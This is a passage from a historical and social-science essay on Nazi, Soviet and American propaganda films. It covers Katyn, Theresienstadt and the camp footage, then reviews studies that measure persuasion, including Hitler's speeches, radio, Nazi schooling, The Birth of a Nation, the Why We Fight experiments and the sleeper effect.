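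The film shows the exhumation and lasts about 13 minutes. Oorlogsbronnen's *Nazi propaganda*, a Dutch archive entry, describes a related film with Swedish narration, in which foreign doctors examine the corpses and relatives try to identify the dead by their belongings. These scenes are distressing and also present evidence.

Welch writes that the German film ran in all the major cinemas, but the censorship record of 8 December 1943, which is probably more reliable, lists it as permitted only in the occupied territories and for foreign workers in the Reich. Tegel reports that Hitler's headquarters cut Katyn footage from the home newsreel at least twice, while the foreign edition kept it. Perhaps the officers there did not want the families of men missing at Stalingrad to see what might have happened to those men. Most Germans therefore seem to have learned about Katyn mainly from newspapers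 and radio.

Goebbels called the campaign a complete triumph. Welch thinks it raised morale only briefly and encouraged hopes of a negotiated peace more than hopes of victory. This judgment covers the whole campaign, and there is little evidence of how the film affected its viewers. In Poland, many families asked the Polish Red Cross whether the news about their relatives was true.

Abroad, the German account was less credible because of its source. Weber (2011), in *Too closely identified with Dr. Goebbels*, quotes the Swedish journalist Christer Jäderlund, who visited the graves in April 1943. Before they saw the bodies, Jäderlund and the other reporters had agreed to give any corpses a few lines at most, because none of them trusted Goebbels. To make its account more credible, the ministry approached the Red Cross, published the findings of an international commission of doctors, and took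 British and American prisoners of war to the site.

Soviet troops recaptured Smolensk in September 1943. Russian Archives' *The Katyn Tragedy* describes footage from 18–24 January 1944 of soldiers carrying corpses on stretchers and Soviet forensic experts examining them, while the writer Aleksei Tolstoy and other members of a special commission watch. The commission blamed the Germans. Wolsza (2019) compares the resulting Soviet film with three others: the German one, a film by the Polish Army's studio that supported the Soviet version, and one that Polish émigrés made in 1953 to show that the Soviets were guilty.

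Both states filmed exhumed bodies and experts bending over them, and a viewer could feel the same horror and pity at either film. The true account dated the killings to spring 1940 and the false one to autumn 1941, but pictures of a grave can't show which date is right. The Polish government in exile built a much better case from documents and witnesses, using lists of names and exact dates to trace how the prisoners had left their camps in the spring of 1940.

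Little is known about how ordinary cinemagoers received the Soviet film, because by then nobody was studying Soviet audiences and expressing doubt openly was dangerous. More is known about officials and lawyers. Weber argues that Goebbels's lack of credibility made the Soviet version more believable. Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg, wrote in 1950 that "both had the opportunity, both had the motive, and both had the barbarism". He thought the evidence was inconclusive.

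Official silence sometimes reflected diplomacy rather than doubt. In a 1976 paper, the British Foreign Office admitted that it privately had no reason to doubt Soviet guilt, but warned that saying so would damage relations with Moscow. The Soviet government admitted responsibility only in 1990.

### Theresienstadt and the liberated camps

In the summer of 1944 the SS had prisoners in Theresienstadt, a ghetto and transit camp in occupied Bohemia, act out pleasant town life for a film. Tegel says it was mainly meant to convince neutral audiences that the Jews had not been harmed. After filming, the SS deported many of the people in it to Auschwitz, including its director, the actor Kurt Gerron, who was murdered there. The film was not ready until March 1945, after Soviet troops had reached Auschwitz, and only a few invited visitors saw it during the war.

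So we can't infer from the film's failure whether neutral viewers would have believed it, and some might well have. In June 1944 a Red Cross delegate had gone to check conditions in the same ghetto. The SS cleaned it up thoroughly beforehand and showed him what they had prepared, and he wrote a favourable report.

Soviet cameramen filmed Majdanek after the Red Army captured it in July 1944, and Auschwitz from late January 1945. They recorded survivors, corpses, heaps of shoes and children holding out their tattooed arms. It is hard to think of more emotionally powerful footage, and the crimes the cameramen recorded were real. But the claims Soviet officials attached to such footage were less accurate. They put the dead at Auschwitz at four million, when the true figure is about 1.1 million, and often failed to say that most of the victims were Jews.

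True reports from a distrusted source met disbelief here too. The correspondent Alexander Werth, who visited Majdanek in August 1944, later recalled that the BBC refused his report because it suspected a Soviet propaganda stunt. MOI Digital's *A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46* reproduces British cinemagoers' comments on the first newsreels of the German–Soviet war. Some felt that the pictures did not justify the commentary's strong words, and one comment was that the film might have been "taken at manoeuvres".

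In April 1945 British newsreels showed the camps that the Western Allies had reached. According to *British Newsreels and the Plight of European Jews, 1933-1945*, the footage convinced the public that reports of atrocities had not been exaggerated. One person told the survey organisation Mass-Observation that they had heard people say "it must be true, because I've seen the pictures". Those people were right, but someone could have said the same about the Soviet film on Katyn and been wrong. British viewers also had more reason to trust a British newsreel than a Soviet one, so trust in the source may have helped convince them.

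### When a lie is safe

A false claim is safest when viewers can't check it, nobody is free to contradict it and it fits what viewers already believe. The Propaganda Ministry seems to have understood the first condition. In April 1944 its newsreel for Germans showed Berlin's bombed buildings, with slogans on the ruins saying that walls might break but hearts did not. Hiding the damage from people who lived among it would have achieved little. That year the ministry also made a colour newsreel for the occupied countries. German History in Documents and Images' *German Color Newsreel (1944)* notes that the first edition of the year shows no destruction until the cameras reach Berlin, and even there people are still getting around the city.

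Katyn shows how much depends on who is allowed to challenge a claim. At Nuremberg the Soviet prosecutors presented their commission's report as an official document, which they expected the court to accept without witnesses. Hermann Göring's lawyer, Otto Stahmer, demanded a public hearing and got one. The judges then left Katyn out of their verdict. In Poland, the government asked the prosecutor Roman Martini to prepare a trial of people who had visited the graves with the Germans. According to Weber, Martini became increasingly convinced that the NKVD was guilty, and was murdered in March 1946. The trial never took place, but other witnesses fled abroad because they feared prosecution as collaborators.

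The Soviet lie also fit what people in the Allied countries already knew by 1944, that the Germans carried out mass shootings. The Soviet prosecutors at Nuremberg submitted 31 reports from the state commission that investigated German crimes, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Report of Soviet Special Commission*. Many of the crimes the commission investigated were real, which made its false report about Katyn easier to accept.

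Prior belief can also lead people to reject true claims, as audiences in occupied countries show. French cinemagoers coughed, whistled and used sneezing powder during German newsreels, including in 1940, when the victories on the screen were real. They never accepted the idea that Britain was the enemy, though they were more receptive to anti-Bolshevism. According to Tegel, people in Luxembourg who had openly jeered at newsreels about the break-up of Czechoslovakia in 1938 were happy to watch *Die goldene Stadt*, an anti-Czech melodrama, four years later. Like *Jud Süß*, the film made few claims that viewers could check.

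### Did defeat do the damage?

Germans might have lost heart in 1943 even if their newsreels had been honest, because they were losing the war and their houses were burning. Tegel concludes that the newsreel's success was ultimately tied to the course of the war. Events in occupied France support this. Protests in cinemas died down in 1941, when audiences had come to think Germany invincible, and grew again as its fortunes declined. Welch quotes a regional report from late in the war which said that morale depended essentially on hunger, "the air terror and the military situation", and didn't mention lying newsreels.

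Defeat can't explain everything, though. Germans changed their minds about Russians partly because they had worked beside them. Well before Stalingrad, an SD report found people disillusioned with over-optimistic forecasts about Britain. Welch dates the report to October 1941, but it mentions a second winter of war, which would place it in 1940, only months after the fall of France. Goebbels came to fear false hopes so much that he played down a real victory, the German recapture of Kharkov in March 1943.

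Exposed falsehoods probably did much of the damage to trust in the newsreel, and defeat made them easier to expose. But losing that trust did not necessarily end people's willingness to carry on with the war. As Jason noted, the home front never collapsed. People who no longer believed Goebbels still feared the Red Army, and in November 1943 Hitler had threatened to execute "slackers" at home. The SD reports can't show how much each of these factors mattered, because the whole country was watching the same newsreel while losing the war.

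## Natural experiments on propaganda

Everyone who went to the cinema in wartime Germany saw the same newsreel, so comparing viewers with non-viewers can't show how it affected Germans. A natural experiment needs people who missed the propaganda for reasons unrelated to their politics. Economists and political scientists have looked for such people using distance from radio transmitters, the limited number of towns a speaker could visit, the availability of theatres for a touring film, and year of birth. Their studies cover either the Nazis or one notorious American film.

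Other differences between places usually complicate these comparisons. Transmitters tend to stand near cities, and city people may vote differently from villagers for reasons unrelated to radio. So researchers often compare changes in support instead of levels. If support rises by 12 points in towns that a campaign reached and by 10 points in similar towns that it missed, they attribute 2 points to the campaign. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that support would have changed by the same amount in both groups of towns without the campaign. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether support changed by similar amounts in both groups before the campaign.

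### The persuasion rate

A difference of 2 points may be large or small, depending on how many people received the message and how many still had a mind to change. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan proposed a measure that allows for both in *The Fox News Effect* (2007). Their *persuasion rate* is the share of people not already convinced whom exposure moves:

persuasion rate = (s₁ − s₀) ÷ [(e₁ − e₀) × (1 − b)]

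Here s₁ and s₀ are the shares of people who support the cause in places the message reached and in places it did not. The shares who heard or saw it in those places are e₁ and e₀, and b is the share who would have supported the cause without any message.

In the invented trial of the railway-crossing film, 46 per cent of viewers and 40 per cent of non-viewers favoured the barrier. Because all of the first group and none of the second saw the film, the persuasion rate is 0.06 ÷ (1 × 0.6), or 10 per cent. This means the film persuaded one in ten of the viewers who would not otherwise have favoured the barrier.

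Now suppose the supporters broadcast their case on the radio. In towns with reception, half the adults listen, and 43 per cent of all adults end up in favour. In towns behind a hill, nobody can listen, and 40 per cent are in favour. The difference is 3 points, but the rate is 0.03 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6), which is again 10 per cent. The broadcast is as persuasive as the film but reaches fewer people.

The formula assumes that the message drives nobody away. A broadcast that wins ten converts and loses eight supporters gets the same score as one that wins two and loses none. The rate also leaves out people who already agreed and became more fervent, so it misses reinforcement, which Kershaw thought Nazi propaganda did best. Calculating the rate also requires a good estimate of who was exposed, which historians seldom have.

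### Hitler's speeches

Modern research on campaign effects began partly as a response to Hitler. The refugee scholar Paul Lazarsfeld, struck by the apparent influence of Hitler's propaganda, surveyed voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential campaign. He found that the campaign mostly activated preferences voters already had. But the two sides in American presidential campaigns are fairly evenly matched, so their efforts may cancel out. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) therefore studies Hitler's own campaigns, which were more lopsided.

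Bavaria lifted its ban on Hitler's public speaking in March 1927. By the election of March 1933 he had made 455 public appearances before a total audience of at least 4.5 million, counting repeat attendance. People understandably connected these appearances with the rise in the Nazi vote over roughly the same period, from under 3 per cent in 1928 to more than 37 per cent in July 1932.

Hitler favoured speaking in places with many voters and, from 1932, in places near an airfield. Selb and Munzert used these and other factors, including the party's earlier results and visits by Goebbels, to estimate how likely each county was to get a speech. They paired counties within ten kilometres of a speech with counties that had been about equally likely to get one but didn't. They left out counties just beyond the ten-kilometre line because people there might have travelled to hear him or heard about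 the speech from neighbours.

Between 1928 and 1930, the Nazi share of eligible voters rose by about 12.7 points in counties without a speech and about 13.1 points in counties with one. The 0.4-point gap could easily be due to chance, and most of the other estimates were also within a point of zero. Neither larger crowds nor repeated visits made a noticeable difference.

The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. President Hindenburg had limited the campaign to six days by emergency decree and didn't campaign himself. Hitler chartered a plane and made 21 appearances. His vote share grew by about 1.2 percentage points more in counties where he had spoken than in comparable counties, which was far too little to win. That estimate rests on only 52 counties, and with so many elections and outcomes to test, one positive result could be luck. But it fits the idea that propaganda works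 better when the other side campaigns little.

Two other results are odd. In the July 1932 election, the Nazi vote grew by about 2.3 points less in the visited counties. Hitler may have put voters off, but it seems at least as likely that the matching failed to remove some difference between the places he visited and the rest. If so, the same flaw could be hiding a modest positive effect in other elections. In 1930, turnout rose by about 2.4 points less in the visited areas than in comparable ones, which tended to hurt the Communists and made no clear difference to the Nazi share of eligible voters. Selb and Munzert connect this with Nazi violence around the rallies. Voters who stayed home because they feared stormtroopers were responding to an emotion without being persuaded.

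Earlier research on the party's ordinary local events found more evidence that Nazi propaganda worked. According to Selb and Munzert, Dieter Ohr found that the Nazi vote grew faster in Hessian communities where the party held more events, and an earlier study of the 1930 campaign found a similar pattern. Neither study dealt as carefully as Selb and Munzert's with the possibility that the party held its meetings where it was already gaining. But local meetings may have mattered even if a visit from Hitler added little. The estimates for Hitler measure what his speeches added to everything else the party was doing, and they leave out any help the speeches gave with fundraising or recruitment.

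The study doesn't separate emotion from information, since Hitler's listeners heard his rage and his claims together. But it casts some doubt on the idea that emotional force is enough to persuade. Hitler was by reputation the most rousing speaker in the country, and aircraft and loudspeakers gave him a reach his rivals could not match. Yet his speeches seem to have moved few votes in a country with a free press and rival parties. Many people in the crowds had probably come because they already supported him.

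### Radio before and after January 1933

Before 1933 Hitler relied on rallies partly because he had little access to the radio. Weimar governments controlled broadcasting, and political content mostly favoured them and opposed the Nazis. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the same transmitters carried Nazi propaganda to the same listeners. Maja Adena and four colleagues used this switch as a natural experiment in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015).

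They estimated the strength of the broadcast signal across the country, then compared areas with good and poor reception. While the Weimar government controlled the programmes, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in areas with good reception. But radio helped the Nazis in the campaign for the election of 5 March 1933, about five weeks after Hitler took office. Selb and Munzert cite this as support for their view that Nazi propaganda had its full effect only once the party controlled the state and the media.

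The reversal also strengthens the study's evidence that radio affected votes. Places with good reception may have been more urban or more liberal, but a lasting difference of that kind should have pushed the vote in the same direction before and after January 1933. It's hard to think of a reason other than the broadcasts why these towns would resist the Nazis for years and then turn towards them within weeks. Arrests and newspaper bans were also changing the campaign by then, but they affected towns with and without good reception.

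These results also count against Speer's testimony at Nuremberg about the power of radio, since radio had hurt his party for several years.

Once the dictatorship was in place, radio helped the party recruit members and encouraged ordinary people to attack Jews and denounce them to the authorities. This effect was strongest in places where antisemitism had been common long before the Nazis. Where it had been rare, the broadcasts backfired, and places with better reception saw less of this behaviour. A single persuasion rate for the whole country would be misleading because it would average these opposite reactions.

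The radio evidence comes closer than the study of speeches to showing that content matters, because the message changed while the medium stayed the same. But several things changed at once: the programmes made different claims, their style was presumably more rousing, and Hitler was now chancellor instead of an opposition leader. Signal strength measures who could listen, not the tone or accuracy of what they heard. The earlier period does suggest that radio could influence votes without Nazi pageantry, because pro-government political news had limited the Nazi vote.

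### Growing up under the Nazis

In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for effects that outlasted the regime by half a century. They used the 1996 and 2006 German General Social Surveys, which asked seven questions about Jews, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7. Together, the two surveys included about 5,300 respondents of German descent in 264 towns and cities.

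Respondents counted as committed antisemites if they answered 6 or 7 on all three questions that the survey asked only about Jews: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly to blame for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their victim status. About one in ten people born in the 1930s met this standard, more than twice the share among people born in the decade before or the decade after. With education and other characteristics held constant, the gap between the 1930s generation and everyone else was 5.8 percentage points, or 3.9 points when the comparison included only people born before 1950.

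People born in the 1920s spent even more of their youth under the regime, so they should show the effect too. They did have more hostile views on average, but only the women among them were more likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical young men joined the Waffen-SS and died in the war. This explanation is convenient for their argument, but they have some evidence for it, since in places with a record of antisemitic activity, their sample includes fewer men born in the 1920s.

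Comparing generations gives weaker evidence than comparing towns that did and didn't receive a signal. Germans born in the 1930s also grew up with air raids, hunger and defeat, and many lost their fathers or their homes. Perhaps these experiences left them bitter, and they directed some of that bitterness at Jews.

Voigtländer and Voth also looked at the votes that explicitly antisemitic parties had won between 1890 and 1912. Their estimates imply that in a town where these parties had won no votes, the share of committed antisemites was about 4 points higher in the 1930s generation than in other generations. In a town where they had averaged 10 per cent of the vote, the gap was about 8 points. Wartime suffering can't easily explain why the gap was larger where these parties had done better before the First World War, though a bitter generation might have been quicker to blame Jews in towns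 where older people already did.

This qualifies the idea that propaganda only reinforces what people believe. Old local prejudice roughly doubled the effect here, but there was an effect without it, and a child of six has few political attitudes to reinforce. The regime's teaching presumably matched the opinions of parents and neighbours, so propaganda could agree with a community's existing prejudices and still give a child new beliefs.

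Voigtländer and Voth also tested whether the extra antisemitism of the generation raised under Nazism was greater in towns with more cinema seats, radio subscribers or Nazi Party members per head. None of these made a difference, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a large one. They conclude that schooling probably caused the extra antisemitism and that radio and cinema propaganda did not.

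The negative result for cinema is weaker evidence than it might seem. Seat counts measure access to films in general, and most films in German cinemas were comedies and melodramas. Schools and the Hitler Youth also showed propaganda films, so a child in a town with few seats could still have watched *Der ewige Jude*. The survey recorded where people lived in 1996 or 2006, and many had surely moved since childhood, which would make any local effect harder to detect. But the survey still showed a correlation with pre-1914 votes despite these moves, so the effect of cinema seats on these children can't have been very strong.

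Voigtländer and Voth reached their conclusion about schools partly by elimination. Every German child had to attend school, so there were no unschooled towns to compare, and the study can't separate the effect of the classroom from that of the Hitler Youth or anything else that was the same everywhere. Their negative result for radio doesn't contradict Adena and her colleagues, who measured what people did in the 1930s, because Voigtländer and Voth measured the beliefs of people who had been children then, sixty years later.

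If schooling accounted for most of the effect, it is hard to argue that claims are unimportant. Teachers presented racial ideology as fact in every subject, including biology, to pupils who had little means of checking it. In the official handbook for Hitler Youth instruction, 45 of the 105 pages covered racial ideology. The lessons contained many false claims, and children had reason to trust the adults who taught them. But the lessons were accompanied by songs, uniforms and camps, and no one can tell from a 1996 survey whether respondents learned to hate from the lessons or from these other experiences.

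### *The Birth of a Nation*

The best-known natural experiment on a single propaganda film concerns D. W. Griffith's *The Birth of a Nation* (1915), the first American blockbuster. The film tells a fictional story of the founding of the Ku Klux Klan after the Civil War, full of racist stereotypes, with the Klan as heroes. No state commissioned it, but it combines emotional mobilisation with false history as thoroughly as *Jud Süß* does.

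*The Birth of a Nation* toured the country as a "road show" for five years, reaching counties at different times and some not at all. In an article named after the film, Ang (2023) found that lynchings and race riots rose sharply in a county when the film arrived. This timing strengthens the result. Counties with a violent history might have been more likely to book the film, but that history alone would not explain why violence rose just when it arrived.

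Timing is less useful for studying slower changes, such as the growth of the revived Klan in the 1920s, so Ang used the location of theatres built before the film's release. Counties with a theatre were more likely to get the road show, and the film could not have influenced where those theatres were built. In an invented example, 60 per cent of counties with a theatre get the film and 20 per cent of the others do. Later, 50 per cent of the theatre counties and 42 per cent of the others have a Klan chapter. Having a theatre raised the chance of a screening by 40 percentage points and the chance of a chapter by 8, so a screening must have raised the chance of a chapter by 8 ÷ 0.4, or 20 points. The persuasion rate corrects for incomplete exposure in the same way.

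The calculation works only if theatres affected the Klan solely by showing the film. This is debatable because a county with a theatre probably had larger towns, more money and more clubs of every kind, and the Klan of the 1920s recruited much like a club. Researchers can adjust for the differences they know of, but there may be others.

With this method Ang found that the film significantly increased local support for the Klan. Counties that the road show visited also had more hate groups and hate crimes a century later. This last finding is the most surprising and the hardest to attribute to a film, since many other causes could have intervened over a hundred years. In *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"*, the economist Kaestner (2023) re-examined the case for all three results, on violence, Klan chapters by 1930 and hate in the twenty-first century. Lynchings and riots were rare in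 any given county and month, so a few cases can strongly influence the estimated effect on violence.

Hatred was only one of the film's effects. In *Reconciliation Narratives*, Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues (2023) also used its screenings and found that the film made public language more patriotic and less divisive, increased military enlistment, and brought the cultures of the North and South closer together. The two studies fit together because the film gave white Americans on both sides of the Civil War a shared story in which black Americans were the villains.

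Ang's study is the strongest evidence so far that a film with a false message can change what people do. A classroom experiment with the same film in the 1930s had measured only attitudes. But Ang compared places that got the film with places that didn't, so the estimated effect combines everything that came with the film, including the melodrama, the supposed history, the publicity and the crowds. An honest film about the same period might have had a smaller effect, or an equally large one in the opposite direction, but no such film toured the country for comparison.

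### The missing study of Nazi and Soviet cinema

No well-known study measures the effects of *Jud Süß* or *Chapaev* as Ang did for *The Birth of a Nation*. The closest for Nazi Germany is the test using cinema seats, which concerns access to cinemas rather than exposure to any particular film. There seems to be no study even that close for Soviet cinema, although a little-cited one may exist.

The effects of Soviet and Nazi propaganda are hard to measure partly because the two states spread it so thoroughly. The compulsory newsreel left no unexposed cinemagoers to serve as a comparison group, and the orders to show *Der ewige Jude* in every Dutch cinema and *Jud Süß* to all of Himmler's men had much the same result.

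Ordinary cinema runs are more promising. Garncarz and Muschol's sample of German cinema programmes shows which films played where and when. A researcher could check whether denunciations of Jews rose in a town in the weeks after *Jud Süß* opened there, compared with towns where it had not yet opened. The gaps between openings might be too short and the surviving police files too incomplete, but the approach is no less plausible than following a road show from 1915.

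Such a study would be better evidence than ticket sales of whether *Jud Süß* made Germans more dangerous to their Jewish neighbours, but it would still compare the whole film with no film. To find out whether the rape scene or the title card about historical fact caused any effect, someone would have to show one audience the film without the scene and another the film without the card, much as Nikiforova did when she cut the opening of *Counterplan*.

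## Controlled experiments with film and video

Nikiforova worked at a film institute and could recut *Counterplan* herself. Most other early researchers could not make a second version of a film, so they used finished films and compared viewers' attitudes before and after a screening, or compared viewers with non-viewers.

### Films in Illinois schools

In *Motion Pictures and the Social Attitudes of Children*, the psychologists Peterson and Thurstone (1933) tested Hollywood films on pupils, mostly in small Illinois towns. The children ticked the statements they agreed with on a form. Each statement had a value not shown on the form, and a child's score was the median value of the statements ticked. A week or two later the children saw a film, usually at a special matinée, and the next morning they filled in the form again.

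The researchers showed *The Birth of a Nation*, which had returned to cinemas in 1931 with a soundtrack, to 434 pupils in Crystal Lake, a town of 3,700 people with no black residents. The school superintendent thought that very few of the children had ever seen a black person. The researchers measured the pupils' attitudes to black people on a scale from 0 to 11, with higher scores being more favourable. Before the film, the average was 7.46, close to the value of the statement that one cannot condemn a whole race for what some of its members do. The day after, the average was 1.48 points lower, most of the way towards the statements that express indifference.

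This was the largest shift in the series. Five months later, Peterson and Thurstone retested 350 of the pupils and found that 62 per cent of the shift remained. The children had almost no experience to weigh against the film, a situation close to the "vacuum" that Kershaw thought had helped antisemitic propaganda in Germany.

The sympathetic film *Son of the Gods* changed children's attitudes nearly as much. In it, an admirable Chinese man brings up a boy who grows into an attractive and able adult, but people never quite accept him because they think he is Chinese. Among 117 pupils, attitudes to the Chinese improved by 1.31 points overnight, and again 62 per cent of the change remained after five months. In a group of 76, about 60 per cent remained after 19 months. Dramas could therefore produce large and lasting changes towards either hostility or respect.

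Emotional force did not guarantee that a film would change attitudes, though. Peterson and Thurstone chose films that they judged to have "affective value" on the issue in question, and several had no measurable effect. One was *Alibi*, a gangster film that the censors of a large city had banned as anti-social. *All Quiet on the Western Front* made pupils clearly more pacifist, while *Journey's End*, another admired anti-war film, hardly changed their attitudes. The gambler in *Street of Chance* is likeable, but pupils judged gambling more harshly after watching the film.

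The main flaw is that the researchers had no comparison group of children who had not seen the film. Eight months after seeing *All Quiet on the Western Front*, pupils were more favourable to war than they had been before it. Peterson and Thurstone could not explain this and suspected that other propaganda had reached the town. If they were right, outside influences could also have affected the results for the other films. The children also filled in the same form before and after a film on its subject, so the brighter ones could probably guess what the researchers were looking for. Neither problem seems likely to account for a change as large and sudden as the one in Crystal Lake.

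### *Why We Fight*

The US Army ran much better experiments ten years later. In 1942 its chief of staff, George Marshall, asked the Hollywood director Frank Capra for a series of films to teach recruits why the country was at war. Capra made seven, each about 50 minutes long, under the title *Why We Fight*. The psychologists Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield reported the army's tests of four of them in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949). *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* (Lowery and De Fleur, 1983) describes that book in detail.

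The War Department assumed that the films would teach recruits facts about the war, that this knowledge would shape their opinions, and that these opinions would make them more willing to accept military life and its sacrifices. Its official aims included "a resentment, based on knowledge of the facts", against the enemy.

The most thorough test used *The Battle of Britain*, a film about the German air attacks of 1940, and involved about 4,200 soldiers. The researchers matched companies on characteristics such as age, region of birth and army test scores, then assigned whole companies, rather than individual men, to see the film or not. They passed off the questionnaire as a general survey of soldiers' opinions. Most of the men filled in one version before the film and another about a week after it. To explain why they were asking again, the researchers printed "revised" across the top of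 the second version. No officers were in the room, and the men did not give their names.

The table shows some of the answers. The last column gives the persuasion rate.

| Answer | Did not see the film | Saw the film | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British planes survived on the ground because they were scattered around the airfields | 21% | 78% | 72% |
| The bombing was an attempt to invade and conquer England | 43% | 58% | 26% |
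| Only determined British resistance prevented a conquest | 48% | 70% | 42% |
| Unconditional surrender is important | 60% | 62% | 5% |
| Would rather join the fighting overseas than serve at home | 38% | 41% | 5% |

The first row measures knowledge of a fact, the next two measure acceptance of an interpretation that the film argues for, and the last two measure the attitudes it was supposed to produce. Differences of less than six points could easily be due to chance, so the last two rows are consistent with no effect. The gaps on questions about resentment of the enemy were one to four points. The film also had little effect on opinions of the British in general. The share who thought Britain was doing all it could to win was seven points higher among viewers, just over the six-point threshold, but the gaps on similar questions were smaller.

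The other films gave much the same results. When the Social Science Research Council announced the book in June 1949, it reported sizable gains in knowledge from all of them, more limited effects on opinions, and little or no effect on motivation.

Disbelief doesn't explain the failure. About 65 per cent of the men who were asked thought *The Battle of Britain* gave a true picture, 33 per cent thought it essentially true but sometimes one-sided, and only 2 per cent thought it untrue or dishonest. Most of them also liked it. About 27 per cent wrote that its purpose was to raise morale or fighting spirit, and they didn't seem to mind.

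### Two readings of the army's result

Those who believe that film persuades through emotion can cite this result as strong support. The soldiers learned the facts, believed them and accepted much of the interpretation, but were no keener to fight. On this reading, the War Department should have made the recruits angry or proud instead of well informed.

But Capra's films were more than illustrated lectures. They used music throughout, montage, trick photography and enemy speeches translated in a foreign accent, and *The Nazis Strike* dwelt on the brutality of the German campaign in Poland. If these techniques were enough to arouse hatred, viewers' answers to the questions about resentment should have shown it. On the opposite reading, the films' emotional techniques achieved almost nothing, and what persuasion occurred came from information, since opinions changed mainly where the film offered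 specific evidence.

A defender of the emotional theory might argue that the films stirred the wrong feelings or too few of them. They had no character like Chapaev or Zoya, whose fate an audience could follow for an hour and a half. This is plausible, but testing it requires an independent measure of how moved the soldiers were. Without one, a defender could explain any failure by saying that the film was not emotional enough.

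Hovland and his colleagues thought that the recruits might already have picked up the films' general message from newspapers and newsreels before the army drafted them. That could explain why attitudes to Britain hardly changed, while knowledge of facts about airfields, which few men had known, increased a great deal. It explains less about the wish to fight, because 62 per cent of the men who did not see the film had not expressed that wish. They had families and were afraid of dying, and a 50-minute film gave them no reason to be less afraid.

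The second reading fits the answers about hatred better than the first, and neither explains the wish to fight very well. Hatred is the better test because a recruit could resent the Germans more at no risk to himself, yet the films barely changed how much recruits resented them. But the experiment cannot show which reading is right, since every viewer got the emotion and the facts together and nobody saw a version with invented facts.

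Men with only grade schooling averaged 16 per cent on a test of facts from the films, compared with 37 per cent for high-school men and 54 per cent for college men. The less educated men sometimes changed their opinions because of points that the better educated did not find valid, so weak arguments can evidently persuade people who are not equipped to judge them.

### One side or both

In 1945 the same researchers changed the content of a message themselves, using radio because it was quicker than film. The army expected a long war against Japan and worried that soldiers would relax once Germany fell, so two recorded commentaries argued that the Pacific war would last at least two more years. One gave only supporting arguments, while the other added four minutes of opposing arguments, like those soldiers had raised in interviews, and rebutted them.

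Both versions raised the share of men who expected more than another year and a half of war from just under 40 per cent to 59 per cent, while the share in a comparison group barely changed. However, the effect of each version depended on the men's initial opinions. Of the men who had at first disagreed, 48 per cent extended their estimates after the two-sided version and 36 per cent after the one-sided one. Of those who already agreed, 23 per cent did so after the two-sided version and 52 per cent after the one-sided one. The one-sided version also worked better on men who had not gone beyond grade school.

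So a propagandist may do best to leave out the other side when the main aim is to reinforce existing views, but has reason to mention it when trying to convert sceptics. Japan surrendered within months, so both commentaries had persuaded men of something false. The researchers did not know that, and the commentaries contained no deliberate lies, which shows that a message full of facts and offered in good faith can still lead its audience to a wrong conclusion.

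### The sleeper effect

Hovland's team also tested some soldiers nine weeks after they watched *The Battle of Britain*, instead of one week after. These men remembered only about half as many of the facts. The researchers expected the film's effect on opinions to fade too, and it did on about a third of the 15 opinion questions. On more than half of the questions, however, the effect was larger after nine weeks than after one. The researchers called this delayed increase the *sleeper effect*.

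The best-known explanation is that people forget the source before they forget the message. A viewer who distrusts a film's maker discounts its argument. Weeks later, the viewer remembers the argument without thinking of who made it, and finds it more convincing. Hovland and Weiss (1951) tested this by attributing the same messages to trustworthy and untrustworthy sources. They found that people could still name the untrustworthy source later, so they proposed that people remember both the source and the message but become less likely to connect them.

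If this explanation is right, a lack of credibility protects an audience only for a while. But it fits the original case badly, because hardly any of the soldiers distrusted the film. Lowery and De Fleur also mention that the delayed effect was more likely in men already inclined towards the opinion, which sounds more like reinforcement.

The sleeper effect has also been hard to reproduce. *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?* (Gillig and Greenwald, 1974) reported seven experiments with 656 people, using videotaped talks on penicillin, medical check-ups and vitamin C, and found no delayed increase in persuasion. It also pointed out that the army result rested on a subset of the opinion questions, with no rule for predicting which ones should show the effect. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled the available experiments and concluded that the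 effect occurs under fairly narrow conditions. The arguments and the reason for distrust must both be strong at first, and the effect is larger when people think carefully about the message and learn the reason for distrust only afterwards. Germans who knew from the start that Goebbels controlled the news did not meet this last condition.

Gillig and Greenwald's search failed, but across three of their experiments, people had about twice as many agreeing thoughts about a talk when they had reason to trust it. In two of the experiments, the researchers told people that the talk came from either a leading medical researcher or a "nature therapist" who opposed modern medicine. In the third, they told people either that the talk was strictly factual or that it did not necessarily draw on facts. Everyone in an experiment heard the same talk, so the difference came from how far they trusted it.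 People who had heard rebuttals a few minutes earlier were also harder to persuade, which supports Garden's view that a free press weakens propaganda.

### Stories, statistics and fear

*Narrative transportation* is absorption in a story so deep that a person pictures the events, feels for the characters and loses track of the surroundings. Psychologists usually measure it by asking people afterwards how absorbed they were. They think it helps persuasion because someone who wants to know what happens next has little attention left for objections, and because events in a story can feel like real experience. Absorption can also work against the film-maker. VGIK's viewers became so absorbed in Jimmy Valentine that they missed the point of *The Great Consoler*.

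Studies that find stronger views among the most absorbed viewers are weak evidence by themselves, since people may become absorbed more easily in a story they already agree with. Experiments that assign people to a story avoid this problem. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (2016) pools such experiments and finds an average correlation of 0.19 between exposure to a story and attitudes that match it, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the groups were of equal size, the average person who got the story would hold attitudes closer to the story's than about 65 in every 100 people who did not. The correlation is 0.17 for both beliefs and intentions. Whether the story was fact or fiction made no consistent difference.

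Many of those studies compared a story with no message. The advantage of stories largely disappears when they are compared with statistics. Across 65 direct comparisons with some 13,000 people, the average difference is a correlation of 0.016, too small to distinguish from zero. *The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025) reviewed 30 earlier reviews and also found an overall advantage for stories but mixed evidence when the alternative was statistics.

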